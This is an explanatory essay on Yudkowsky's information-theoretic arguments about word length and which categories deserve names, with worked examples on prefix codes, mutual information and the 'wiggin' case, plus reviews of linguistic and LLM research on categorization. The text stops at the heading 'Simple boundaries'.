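# Mutual information and density in thingspace: Yudkowsky on why some categories are better than others

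## Entropy and the case for giving short words to frequent things

*Entropy, and Short Codes* and *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* are two short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published them on the blog Overcoming Bias on February 22 and 23, 2008, as part of a series called A Human's Guide to Words. Both use information theory, the mathematics of how compactly people can send messages, to argue against the common saying "I can define a word any way I like." Yudkowsky thinks people who repeat it stop asking how to define words well. The first essay is about which of the things people talk about should have short names. The second is about which bundles of properties deserve a name at all, and its example is "wiggin", an invented word for a person with green eyes and black hair.

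Both essays build on *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, which Yudkowsky wrote earlier in the series. It describes an imaginary space, called thingspace, in which each property of a thing is a dimension. A robin has a mass (about 0.07 kilograms), a volume, a color, a top flying speed and a sequence of DNA, so it is a single point in thingspace, with a coordinate for everything one could know about it. Bigger robins are also heavier, so robins fall roughly along a line when plotted by mass and volume. When other birds are included, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight groups near each other, with penguins and ostriches some way off. A cluster is a group of things that lie close together because they share many properties, and Yudkowsky thinks words like "bird" work by pointing at clusters.

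### Counting questions

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a single well-chosen yes-or-no question removes. If a system is equally likely to be in any of eight states, three questions will always find the state, since each one halves the field, and the entropy is 3 bits. Yudkowsky's main example is less even. It has four states, and he gives each a codeword made of 1s and 0s:

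| State | Probability | Codeword | Length | 2^(−length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y2 | 1/4 | 01 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Y3 | 1/8 | 001 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Y4 | 1/8 | 000 | 3 | 1/8 |

Each symbol answers a yes-or-no question. "Is the first symbol 1?" is enough to identify the state half the time. If the answer is no, "Is the second symbol 1?" identifies it in half of the remaining cases, and a third question identifies it in the rest. The average number of questions is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75.

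A fixed-length code (00, 01, 10, 11) takes two symbols per message, so the variable-length code saves about 250 symbols in a thousand messages. The saving depends on which state has which codeword. Reversing the assignment, with 000 for Y1, 001 for Y2, 01 for Y3 and 1 for Y4, raises the average to 2.625 symbols per message, which is worse than the fixed-length code.

The general formula for the entropy of a system S is

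H(S) = −Σ P(Sᵢ) log₂ P(Sᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the states. A state with probability 1/8 contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits.

The average number of questions equals the entropy here because every probability is a power of one half. A reader of the essay tried the probabilities 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, whose entropy is about 1.91 bits, and could find no scheme that averaged fewer than 2 questions. No such scheme exists for a single message, but encoding many messages together can lower the average per message. Another commenter considered a system with two states, of probability 7/8 and 1/8. Finding the state of one copy always takes a whole question, though its entropy is only 0.54 bits. Asking about two copies at once, starting with "Are they both in the likely state?", lowers the average to 87/64 questions for the pair, or about 0.68 per copy. Larger batches can bring the average per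 copy as close to the entropy as we like.

### Why short codewords run out

Shortening Y4 from 000 to 10 would make the code ambiguous. A listener who heard 1001 couldn't tell whether it meant Y4 followed by Y2 (10, 01) or Y1 followed by Y3 (1, 001). The original code avoids this problem because it is a prefix code, meaning no codeword is the beginning of another, so the listener always knows where one ends. Yudkowsky concludes that "short words are a conserved resource."

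Yudkowsky doesn't quantify the limit on how short the codewords can be, but a standard result, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, does. For any binary code whose messages have only one reading, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1. For prefix codes, you can see why by counting strings. There are eight possible strings of three symbols. The codeword 1 uses up the four that begin with 1, the codeword 01 uses up two more, and 001 and 000 take one each. No strings are left, so the last column of the table adds up to 1. With 10 in place of 000, the total would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 9/8, so some messages must have more than one reading, and 1001 is an example.

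Y4 can still have a two-symbol name if another state's name gets longer. Lengthening Y2's name from two symbols to three frees exactly the eighth of the code space that Y4's shorter name requires. But the change saves a symbol an eighth of the time and adds one a quarter of the time, so the average rises to 1.875 symbols.

Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* that, by the same inequality, a prefix code can be as short as any other code with unambiguous messages, so a cleverer kind of code doesn't help either. Human language is less strict. It allows words that sound alike when context separates them, and writing has spaces, so "a" can be a word even though "at" begins with it. Short words are still scarce, because an alphabet of 26 letters yields only 26 one-letter strings and 676 two-letter strings, many of which are unpronounceable.

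### From length to probability

In the best code, a state with probability p has a codeword of length −log₂ p, as near as whole symbols allow. Conversely, someone who gives a thing a three-symbol name is acting as if it will come up one time in eight. This is the probability of needing to mention the thing, which may have little to do with how common it is. For example, people talk about chairs more than about air molecules, even though air molecules vastly outnumber chairs.

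Yudkowsky connects this to minimum description length, a formal version of Occam's razor. The method adds the length of each hypothesis, written in an efficient code, to the length of the data, written in a code that assumes the hypothesis is true, and selects the hypothesis with the shortest total. If lengths are negative logarithms of probabilities, the total for a hypothesis H and data D is −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H). The hypothesis that minimizes this total maximizes P(H) × P(D|H), so by Bayes's rule it is the most probable hypothesis given the data. Good compression and good reasoning therefore favor the same hypothesis, which lets Yudkowsky move from the length of words to the quality of inferences. The result depends on the code for hypotheses, because choosing a different code amounts to choosing different prior probabilities.

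His example from psychology is the word "chair", which has one syllable, while the more specific "recliner" and the more general "furniture" have three each. People sit in nearly all chairs with the same movements and for the same reasons. Knowing that a chair is a recliner adds little to this, and furniture includes beds and tables, which people use quite differently. Psychologists call "chair" a basic-level category. The term comes from Eleanor Rosch and colleagues' *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), which reported experiments on such three-level hierarchies. When people listed the attributes of things, they gave few that all furniture shares, many that chairs share, and hardly any more for a particular kind of chair. Their descriptions of how they move when using the objects showed a similar pattern, and they mostly used the middle level when naming pictures.

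Yudkowsky adds that basic-level categories tend to have short names, with some exceptions. One reader asked why "furniture" should be longer than "chair" when it is hardly a rare or abstract word. Another suggested that people most often use words that are neither too general nor too specific, since a person planning a banquet asks for sixty chairs and ten tables more often than for seventy pieces of furniture. That is a guess about frequency, and linguists have studied the general version of it extensively.

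### Do real languages work this way?

In 1935 the linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. Linguists call this Zipf's law of abbreviation. Levshina (2022), in *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*, cites a test on 986 languages from 80 families that found the expected correlation in every one. Ferrer-i-Cancho (2025), in *On the class of coding optimality of human languages*, puts that sample at 14% of the world's languages. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) shows that the law also holds for the time speakers take to pronounce words in the 46 languages it covers, so the law is not an artifact of spelling.

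A correlation can be universal and still weak, so researchers have also measured how close languages come to the optimum. The newest measurement is by Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of word lengths*. They use the lengths and frequencies of a language's words to calculate two benchmarks. The first is the average length if lengths were assigned to words at random. The second is the average if the most frequent word had the shortest form, the next most frequent the next shortest, and so on. The score is the fraction of the gap between the two benchmarks that the language has closed.

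Yudkowsky's four states show how the scale works. Random assignment of his codewords averages 2.25 symbols, and the best assignment averages 1.75. Starting from the best assignment, swapping the codewords of Y1 and Y2 raises the average to 2, a score of 50%, while swapping those of Y2 and Y3 raises it to 1.875, a score of 75%. Petrini and colleagues found that real languages fall between these scores, averaging 62% or 67% for length in written characters, depending on the collection of texts, and 65% for spoken duration. A language falls short of 100% when a more frequent word is longer than a less frequent one. In one of their English texts, "the" appears 1,441 times and has three letters, while "of" appears 620 times and has two.

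That score measures how well a language assigns its existing word lengths, not whether all its words could be shorter. An earlier measure, which compared average word length with the theoretical minimum for an alphabet, put languages at only 30% to 40% of the optimum. Parts of the vocabulary can also depart from the overall pattern. *How communicatively optimal are exact numeral systems?* (2026) identifies a number of languages with many number terms in which numerals are not as short as they could be, counted in morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words).

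### Frequency or predictability

A more serious challenge came from researchers who agreed with Zipf that languages are efficient but disagreed with him about what they are efficient at. Context usually helps a listener predict the next word. After "to be or not to", for example, the word "be" carries almost no information. A word's surprisal, −log₂ of its probability given its context, measures how much information it carries. In *Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) found that a word's average surprisal given the words just before it predicted its length better than its frequency did in 11 European languages. They proposed that speakers benefit from a steady flow of information, close to the most a listener can take in, so words that carry more information should take longer to say.

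The result was influential, but it did not hold up well under reanalysis. Meylan and Griffiths (2021), in *The Challenges of Large-Scale, Web-Based Language Datasets*, looked at the "words" in the original analysis and found many stray strings from the web. The English list included "hahaha" and "hmmm", the Polish list "taaaak", and the Spanish list the English words "although" and "however". When they kept only strings found in a dictionary and encoded accented letters properly, surprisal still predicted word length better than frequency in only two of the 11 languages, English and French. Frequency was significantly better in five: Czech, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Swedish. They also compared words for a matched list of about 1,300 concepts across languages, and frequency was the better predictor in all three of their datasets.

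Other studies got similar or less clear results. Koplenig, Kupietz and Wolfer (2022), in *Testing the Relationship between Word Length, Frequency, and Predictability*, used a 43-billion-word collection of German. Frequency predicted word length better than surprisal did for the 25,000 most common words, though surprisal did better in some analyses that included 100,000 words or more. Levshina tested a more varied set of seven languages. Frequency was the best predictor in Finnish and Hungarian, surprisal given the previous word was best in Indonesian, and surprisal given the *next* word was best in Arabic, Spanish and Turkish. Levshina attributes some of these differences to grammar. For example, an Arabic adjective follows its noun and is easy to predict from it, but it is still long because it carries a definite article and often a suffix.

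Pimentel and colleagues ran the broadest re-test, covering 13 languages and estimating surprisal with neural language models, which give far better estimates than the word counts earlier researchers used. They also corrected the theory. Suppose a word has a surprisal of 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, all equally likely, and the listener can handle 2 bits per letter. The average surprisal is 4 bits, so the 2011 formula makes the word two letters long, which is far too short for the eleventh context. A length of seven letters minimizes the squared deviation from the listener's capacity.

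Even with the better formula, frequency gave the smallest prediction error in all 13 languages and the strongest correlation in all except English. Oddly, the better the language model, the worse surprisal did. Pimentel and colleagues suspect that weak models had made the 2011 theory look better than it was, because their estimates of surprisal follow raw frequency more closely. The test has limits, since all the text came from Wikipedia and the languages are mostly Eurasian. The derivation for surprisal also ignores more real-world constraints than the one for frequency, which may bias the comparison. Still, *Looking forward* (2025), an overview of the field, also favors frequency.

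This supports Yudkowsky's version of the claim, in which the goal is the shortest average message. Because a word has one standard form for every context, its contribution to that average is its length times its overall frequency, regardless of context. If surprisal had predicted word length better than frequency, languages would still have looked efficient, but at something other than the goal in his essay.

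Context seems to matter when speakers can choose between forms, such as "rhino" and "rhinoceros". Kanwal, Smith and colleagues found that people using an artificial language chose short words in contexts that made the words predictable (*Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*).

### Where the pattern comes from

This doesn't prove that efficiency *causes* the pattern. A monkey hitting keys at random, space bar included, also produces "words" of which the shortest are the most frequent, because each extra letter makes a given string less likely. Some researchers have concluded from this that the law means little. Petrini and colleagues reply that random typing is a poor baseline. It is itself an optimal code, because the procedure ties a string's probability to its length, and people don't choose words that way. The law is also not inevitable.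 *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) notes that some communication systems lack it.

An experiment can get closer to the cause. In *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017) recruited 124 people online and taught them names for two alien plants. One plant appeared 24 times in training and the other 8 times. Each plant had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". In the main condition, people then played in pairs. One player chose a name and held down the mouse button to send it, with one letter appearing every 1.2 seconds. The partner guessed which plant it meant. The fastest and most accurate pair would win a bonus.

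The best strategy is to use "zop" for the common plant and the long name for the rare one. This averages 4 letters a message with no ambiguity, compared with 7 for using long names throughout and 6 for giving "zop" to the rare plant. Most pairs found it. In the other conditions, the researchers removed the time pressure, the partner or both. People mostly used long names for everything when they had a partner but no time pressure, and mostly used "zop" for everything when they had time pressure but no partner. The law of abbreviation emerged reliably only when players had to be both quick and clear.

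According to the paper's breakdown, about 14 of the 40 players in the main condition settled on something else, and some consistently gave the short name to the rare plant. The authors suspect that pairs who happened to start that way found it too hard to switch. Real languages may contain many such accidents. The experiment also had just two meanings and three names, with a clock on the screen and a prize for speed, so it shows that these pressures can produce the law, but not how much of it they produced in English or Turkish.

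In a more recent experiment, reported in *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, people learned sets of sequences that passed from one generation of learners to the next, but did not use them to communicate. Shorter units were still more frequent, though the pattern did not strengthen over the generations. So the need to communicate is probably not the only source of the law.

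### Tigers

One reader commenting on the second essay objected that even an ideal language would not minimize average message length, because some rare messages, such as those about tigers, are urgent.

The objection is right, and the mathematics can account for it. If cᵢ measures how much each symbol of delay matters for message i, we should minimize Σ pᵢcᵢlᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the message and lᵢ is the length of its codeword. The Kraft–McMillan budget stays the same. This is the original problem with pᵢcᵢ in place of pᵢ, so the ideal length is −log₂ qᵢ, where the qᵢ are the values pᵢcᵢ rescaled to add up to 1. Doubling a message's urgency, cᵢ, shortens its ideal codeword by one symbol relative to the others.

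Suppose that Y4, which comes up an eighth of the time, means "tiger", and that delay does eight times as much harm for it as for the others. Weighting each probability by that harm gives Y1 to Y4 weights of 4/15, 2/15, 1/15 and 8/15. The best code for these weights gives the tiger one symbol, Y1 two, and Y2 and Y3 three each. The average message grows from 1.75 symbols to 2.25, so the language is worse by Yudkowsky's original standard. But the average harm from delay falls from 4.375 to 3.125 units, a drop of more than a quarter.

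The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to delay, which may not be true of tigers. A warning that takes two seconds could be as good as one that takes one, while a warning that takes four could be useless. A designer would then want a hard limit on the length of the warning word, even if that raised the average length. None of the word-length studies weighs words by urgency, so it is unclear how far real vocabularies allow for it.

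Yudkowsky's basic point still holds, because some labels are better than others and one can calculate which. But the calculation must now include what people stand to lose, as well as how often they say things. Two villages that mention tigers equally often could still need different words for them if only one has a fence to keep tigers out, since the people there have less to lose.

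## When a category deserves a word: the argument from mutual information

A thing's frequency determines how long its name should be. Yudkowsky argues in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* that whether it deserves a name at all depends on how much some of its properties let us infer about others.

His first example has a system X with eight equally likely states and a system Y with four. Finding the state of X takes three yes-or-no questions and finding the state of Y takes two, so one might expect to need five for both. But suppose the states are numbered, and X and Y are always both odd or both even. Once three questions have shown that X is in state 5, Y can only be in state 1 or state 3, and one more question settles it. Starting with Y also takes four questions. The pair therefore has an entropy of 4 bits instead of 5, and the missing bit is the mutual information:

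I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1.

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing the other, and it is the same in both directions. Yudkowsky leaves the reader to work out how this can be true when all ravens are black but not all black things are ravens. Suppose that one bird in a thousand is a raven, one in ten is black, and all ravens are black. Learning that a bird is a raven makes it ten times as likely to be black, raising the probability from 10% to 100%. Learning that a bird is black also makes it ten times as likely to be a raven, but only raises that probability from 0.1% to 1%.

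Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, meaning that P(x,y) equals the independence baseline, P(x)P(y), for every combination of x and y. Dividing both sides by P(y) gives P(x|y) = P(x), so learning y doesn't change your belief about x, and neither variable is evidence about the other.

### Checking Yudkowsky's sum

For a less tidy example, Yudkowsky takes the four-state system from his previous essay, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and pairs it with a two-state system Z, with probabilities 3/8 and 5/8. He gives one table in which the two are independent and another in which they are not. The two tables fit side by side:

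| Combination | Actual probability | Independence baseline | log₂(actual/baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1Y1 | 12/64 | 12/64 | 0 |
| Z1Y2 | 8/64 | 6/64 | +0.415 |
| Z1Y3 | 1/64 | 3/64 | −1.585 |
| Z1Y4 | 3/64 | 3/64 | 0 |
| Z2Y1 | 20/64 | 20/64 | 0 |
| Z2Y2 | 8/64 | 10/64 | −0.322 |
| Z2Y3 | 7/64 | 5/64 | +0.485 |
| Z2Y4 | 5/64 | 5/64 | 0 |

Yudkowsky is confident that the entropy of the pair is less than the sum of the entropies of Y and Z, but says he hasn't checked. He is right, though the difference is small. Y has an entropy of 1.75 bits and Z about 0.954, for a total of 2.704. The pair has an entropy of 2.664 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.04 bits.

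The last column shows the pointwise mutual information of each combination, which measures how much more often the combination occurs than it would if the variables were independent. Mutual information is the average of this column, weighted by the actual probabilities, and it is never negative, even though single entries can be.

A word names one combination, so its value depends on that combination's entry. Ideal codewords for Z1 and Y2 take 1.415 and 2 bits, a total of 3.415. The two occur together an eighth of the time, so a single codeword for the combination takes 3 bits and saves 0.415. Z2Y2 is just as common, so its codeword would also take 3 bits, but the codewords for Z2 and Y2 total only 2.678 bits, so naming the combination would make messages longer.

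Short codewords are still scarce. If every combination had its ideal codeword, the shorter ones for Z1Y2 and Z2Y3 would save an average of 0.105 bits per message, and the longer ones for Z1Y3 and Z2Y2 would add 0.065, which leaves the net saving of 0.04 bits.

### From "human" to "wiggin"

Yudkowsky applies this argument to an old definition of "human" as "mortal featherless biped", asking why we have the word if we could always say the definition instead.

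In an efficient code, listing the properties takes as many symbols as their separate codewords combined. This is the right length if the combination occurs as often as it would if the properties were independent. If it occurs more often, it should have a shorter codeword, which means a word of its own. But it can only occur more often if some of the properties make others more likely. Featherless bipeds, for example, must be mortal more often than things in general are. A word therefore shortens messages in the same cases in which it lets people infer some properties from others. "Human" supports many such inferences, because someone who sees a talking, clothed figure can infer that it has broad nails and that hemlock would poison it.

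Exploiting a correlation doesn't strictly require a new word. After Z1, the probability of Y2 is 1/3 instead of 1/4, so a code that changed with context could send Y2 in 1.585 bits and reach the same total of 3 bits. But human words mostly keep the same form whatever comes before them, so a new word is the more practical way to get the saving.

"Wiggin", an invented word for a person with green eyes and black hair, can be useful in two ways. Green-eyed people may be more likely than average to have black hair, so that each trait is evidence of the other. Or the two traits together may predict something else, such as a taste for ketchup. In that case, you would have to observe both traits, but you could then infer the taste for ketchup.

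If neither is true, the word is useless. Suppose 2% of people have green eyes, half have black hair, and the two are independent. Then 1% of people are wiggins, and an ideal codeword for them takes 6.64 bits, the same as "green-eyed" (5.64) and "black-haired" (1) together. In reality, wiggins are probably rarer than this baseline, like Z2Y2, because green eyes are most common in northern Europe, where black hair is fairly unusual. Eye color would then be evidence about hair color, but the word would still name the wrong combination.

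Yudkowsky also thinks that someone who defines a word implicitly promises that it will be useful. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful, and so take remarks to imply more than they literally state. A speaker who defines "wiggin" therefore implies that the word will help somebody make inferences or shorten messages. If it can't do either, Yudkowsky calls the word a lie, because defining it suggests that the people it names are worth distinguishing as a group.

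"Lie" fits a speaker who knows that the word predicts nothing. Someone who sincerely believed that wiggins love ketchup would only be mistaken, and Yudkowsky adds that an empty word is at least an error. One reader objected that boundaries can follow the density of things only to the best of our knowledge. Another replied that probability density is already the best of our knowledge, and Yudkowsky pointed the first reader to that reply. A word can therefore be reasonable when someone coins it and turn out to be an error later.

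The reader who raised the objection also worried that such a language would have no words for rare but important things, such as "albino" and "genius". The argument doesn't imply this, because whether a combination deserves a word depends on how its frequency compares with the baseline. Suppose that very pale skin and very pale eyes each occurred in one person in 10,000 in some population. If they were independent, they would occur together in one person in 100 million. If they actually occurred together in one person in 20,000, the combination would be 5,000 times as common as the baseline, and a word for it would save about 12 bits each time someone used it. People should therefore have a word for it, though a fairly long one, since they would seldom need it.

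### The ketchup case

It might seem safe to look for good categories by checking which pairs of properties go together. The ketchup example shows why this can fail. Let green eyes and black hair be independent, each with probability 1/2, and let people like ketchup when they have exactly one of the two:

| Green eyes | Black hair | Likes ketchup | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 1/4 |
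| yes | no | yes | 1/4 |
| no | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| no | no | no | 1/4 |

Suppose half of all people like ketchup, and so do half of green-eyed people and half of black-haired people. Each pair of these properties has zero mutual information, so a survey that compared them two at a time would find no relationship. But a person's eye color and hair color together determine whether they like ketchup.

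Total correlation extends mutual information to more than two variables. It is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Each of the three properties here has an entropy of 1 bit, and the joint entropy is 2 bits because there are four equally likely cases, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

In the first row, wiggins never like ketchup. The word takes 2 bits, the same as "green-eyed" and "black-haired" together, so it saves nothing as an abbreviation of its definition. But it also conveys the dislike of ketchup, which would take a third bit to state. All three facts occur together with probability 1/4, against a baseline of 1/8, so their pointwise mutual information is 1 bit. A bundle can therefore deserve a word even if its defining properties are unrelated, and comparing the larger bundle with its baseline shows whether it does.

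### Kinds whose members are not alike

Philosophers have a related debate about natural kinds, the groupings that support successful generalizations. In a leading account, Richard Boyd describes a natural kind as a group of properties that often occur together, usually because some mechanism maintains them. Martínez argues in *Synergic Kinds* that properties can form a natural kind without often occurring together.

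Martínez's counterexample is a noisy version of the ketchup case. In one of his model worlds, a property is usually present when exactly one of two others is. No single property is evidence for any other, but two of them together strongly predict the third. Information theorists call this synergy. The opposite is redundancy, in which properties repeat each other's information. Martínez also describes a love triangle. Ralph and Peg are best friends and both love Quinn, so any two of them often go to the mall together, but all three almost never do. Seeing Ralph and Quinn at the mall together is therefore evidence that Peg isn't there.

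Boyd himself handles dissimilar members by giving them conditional properties. Male and female triplewart seadevils, a species of fish with extreme differences between the sexes, would all share properties of the form "if male, then such-and-such". Martínez objects that it is unclear what would have been true of a particular male if he had been female. The conditional properties also don't help with inference, because anyone using them must look up the original properties anyway. Martínez's scientific examples include epistasis, in which genes jointly affect a trait, such as the shape of fruit-fly wings, in ways that their separate effects don't reveal.

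He proposes replacing co-occurrence with a weaker requirement, that the properties can't be split into two groups that carry no information about each other. The three properties in the ketchup case meet this requirement, but it doesn't determine which people to name, since everyone has some combination of eyes, hair and taste. Yudkowsky's comparison with the baseline does pick out specific combinations. Four of the eight possible ones are twice as common as independence predicts, and the other four never occur. The four that occur don't form one larger cluster in thingspace, because any two of them differ in two of the three properties.

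Martínez's earlier paper, *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*, also proposes measuring how natural a kind is by averaging, over all its properties, the information that one property carries about another. That information is log₂ of P(F|F′)/P(F), the pointwise mutual information again. Having wings carries more information about the other properties of birds than having eyes does, because it makes feathers, a beak and egg-laying much more likely. However, the average weights each property by how often it occurs, so a rare kind can score low even if its properties go together very reliably. A measure for choosing words would have to give rare but reliable categories such as "albino" a higher score.

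### An older measure from psychology

Psychologists had already tried to put a number on how good a category is. One early measure, cue validity, is the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature. It favors broad categories, since a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a better measure, category utility, in 1985. For a single category c, one version of it is

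CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²],

where the sum runs over every possible value f of every feature. The squares come from a guessing game. Someone who guesses each value as often as it occurs gets a value with probability p right p² of the time, so the bracket measures how much knowing the category improves the guesses. The factor P(c) counts against narrow categories, while very broad ones improve the guesses only a little. This helps explain why people favor basic-level categories such as "chair".

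In the ketchup case, someone guessing blindly gets 1.5 of the three properties right on average. Someone who knows that the person is a wiggin gets all three right, a gain of 1.5. Wiggins are a quarter of the population, so the category utility of "wiggin" is 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375.

But if ketchup were unrelated to eyes or hair, the score would still be 0.25, because the label would still reveal eyes and hair. Category utility therefore gives a positive score to a word that Yudkowsky would call empty. Unlike category utility, his argument accounts for the effort of simply listing the defining properties. Leaving those properties out of the sum would fix the problem here but miss cases in which they predict each other.

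### Are real categories efficient?

The most extensive tests concern color. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used the names that speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialized societies had given to 330 colored chips, along with similar data for American English. They scored each language on two kinds of mutual information. Complexity is the information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is the information it carries about the actual color. A language with a single color word scores zero on both, while one with a different word for every chip is as accurate as possible but very complex.

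The information bottleneck, a method from machine learning, finds the most efficient system for each trade-off between complexity and accuracy. It minimizes complexity − β × accuracy, where a higher β puts more weight on accuracy. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the languages were nearly as efficient as these ideal systems. For languages they had held out when setting up the model, the average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common color words. The ideal systems also divided the colors much as the real languages do, although only β varied from one language to another.

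The model needs an estimate of how often people talk about each color, which the researchers inferred from the naming data instead of measuring in speech. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced the main result and noted that languages tend toward the simple end of the range.

Color is an awkward test of Yudkowsky's argument, because he thought primitive words like "red", which describe raw experience, might be an exception. The color studies also measure how well a set of words divides a continuous space, not whether some properties of a thing predict others. Animals and household objects are closer to his examples, and *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the result to them.

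Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a different conclusion about people. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and examined how more than 40 language models represent the same words internally, as points in a high-dimensional space. They grouped the points into clusters with the k-means algorithm. The clusters agreed moderately well with human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were much worse at matching human judgments of how typical an item is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, with correlations below 0.2 for most models.

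Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by adding its complexity to its distortion, the average squared distance between items and the center of their category. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

The comparison is weak evidence that human categories are inefficient. It measures distances in the models' own spaces, and k-means is designed to make those distances small. Human categories were not fitted to those spaces, so they were almost bound to look worse. A fairer test would measure distortion by how similar people judge the items to be. The weak match on typicality doesn't depend on this score, so it is better evidence that the models' representations differ from ours.

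The results in *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) suggest the opposite of that study's, though the paper was not a reply to it. Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 language models on color naming and measured accuracy using a model of human color perception. Many of the language models used simpler color-naming systems than English speakers do, but the best, including Google's Gemini 2.0, came close to English.

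They then gave four of the better models made-up color words with randomly assigned meanings. In each round, a model saw a sample of labeled colors and then labeled all 330. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The naming systems became more efficient and more like human ones, mostly within about four rounds. Gemini's ended up covering roughly the same range of complexity as human languages, while the other three models settled on simpler systems.

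The prompts never mentioned color and described each chip only by three numbers. But the models may have recognized these as standard red, green and blue values, which are common in text online. In the English naming test, all the models did poorly when the researchers switched to coordinates that better match human perception. In a smaller trial, Gemini also developed increasingly compact categories for images of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Familiar color codes couldn't have helped there, but Imel and Zaslavsky have not yet tested whether those categories are efficient.

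## Which properties, which boundaries and whose purposes

*Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* ends with a rule for carving reality at its joints, an old phrase for following nature's existing divisions. The rule is to draw boundaries around the regions of thingspace where probability is unusually dense. A reader called Will asked what distance metric this assumed. A map can show where people are concentrated because everyone agrees on the size of a square mile. But thingspace has one axis for weight and another for the number of copies of a gene, and there is no agreed way to compare a difference in grams with a difference in gene copies.

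Will asked whether (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is. In a straight line it is, at 1.73 versus 3. But if you add up the differences along each axis, as when walking city blocks, both points are 3 away. Straight-line distance suits positions in space, but it may not suit coordinates that stand for energy use, weight and genes.

Yudkowsky replied that a program can draw boundaries without using distances, by assigning each thing to the category that makes its properties most probable. For methods that do use distances, he mentioned the standard trick of rescaling the space so that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, which he called ad hoc but apparently useful. But this rescaling would turn the line that robins form on a plot of mass against volume into a round cloud, in which mass no longer predicts volume.

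### Stretching and turning the axes

Stretching an axis unevenly can create dense regions where there were none. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are equally likely to be any length between 1 and 2 centimeters. The cubes are spread evenly along an axis for side length, but on an axis for volume, which runs from 1 to 8 cubic centimeters, they are four times as dense at the small end as at the large end.

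Density relative to the independence baseline doesn't have this problem. If you stretch the axis for x, the density p(x,y) falls at each point by the same factor as p(x). The ratio

p(x,y) / [p(x)p(y)]

therefore stays the same, and so does the mutual information, which averages the logarithm of this ratio. This is also the more faithful reading of the rule, because Yudkowsky calls a probability unusually high when it exceeds what the separate probabilities of the properties would indicate.

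Rotating the axes matters more, because it can create mutual information between properties that had none. Two independent properties with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and variances of 1 and 4 have zero mutual information. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new properties, which are the sum and difference of the old ones apart from a change of scale. Each new property has a variance of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. For Gaussian variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which is about 0.32 bits here.

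Someone who describes the same things by the sum and the difference can infer one property from the other, which they couldn't do with the original properties. The baseline therefore depends on which properties we treat as basic. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell later tried to remove this dependence.

Using every property doesn't solve the problem of which ones to choose. Yudkowsky's thingspace has axes for mass, volume and density, and any two of these determine the third. All objects therefore lie on one surface in those three dimensions, and the surface is infinitely dense relative to the baseline. Adding an axis for mass in pounds next to the one for mass in kilograms would produce another perfect correlation, but nobody would learn anything from it. In his next essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), he concedes that thingspace may be too poorly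 defined to have a size.

Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", from the 1960s, makes the difficulty worse. It implies that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things have as many properties in common as any other two. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a quick version that treats every group of things as a property. Suppose the universe contains only two ducklings and a cygnet. They form seven possible groups: three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. The ducklings share two of these groups, their own pair and the group of all three. Each duckling also shares two groups with the cygnet. In a thingspace with an axis for each group, every animal would be equally far from every other, so there would be no clusters.

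In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Ben Blumson considers several ways to avoid counting odd properties, such as "is the first duckling or the cygnet". The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted "red and square" as a property, but not "red or square" or "not red". Blumson argues that this rule would leave each thing with at most one property, so no two things would resemble each other. He also denies that the trouble comes from there being infinitely many properties, since the argument works with three animals. His own solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to the natural or important ones.

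That avoids the absurd result, but somebody has to supply the weights. How often black hair and green eyes occur together is a fact about the world, but it matters to the choice of words only after people have decided that hair and eyes are worth counting.

### Simple boundaries

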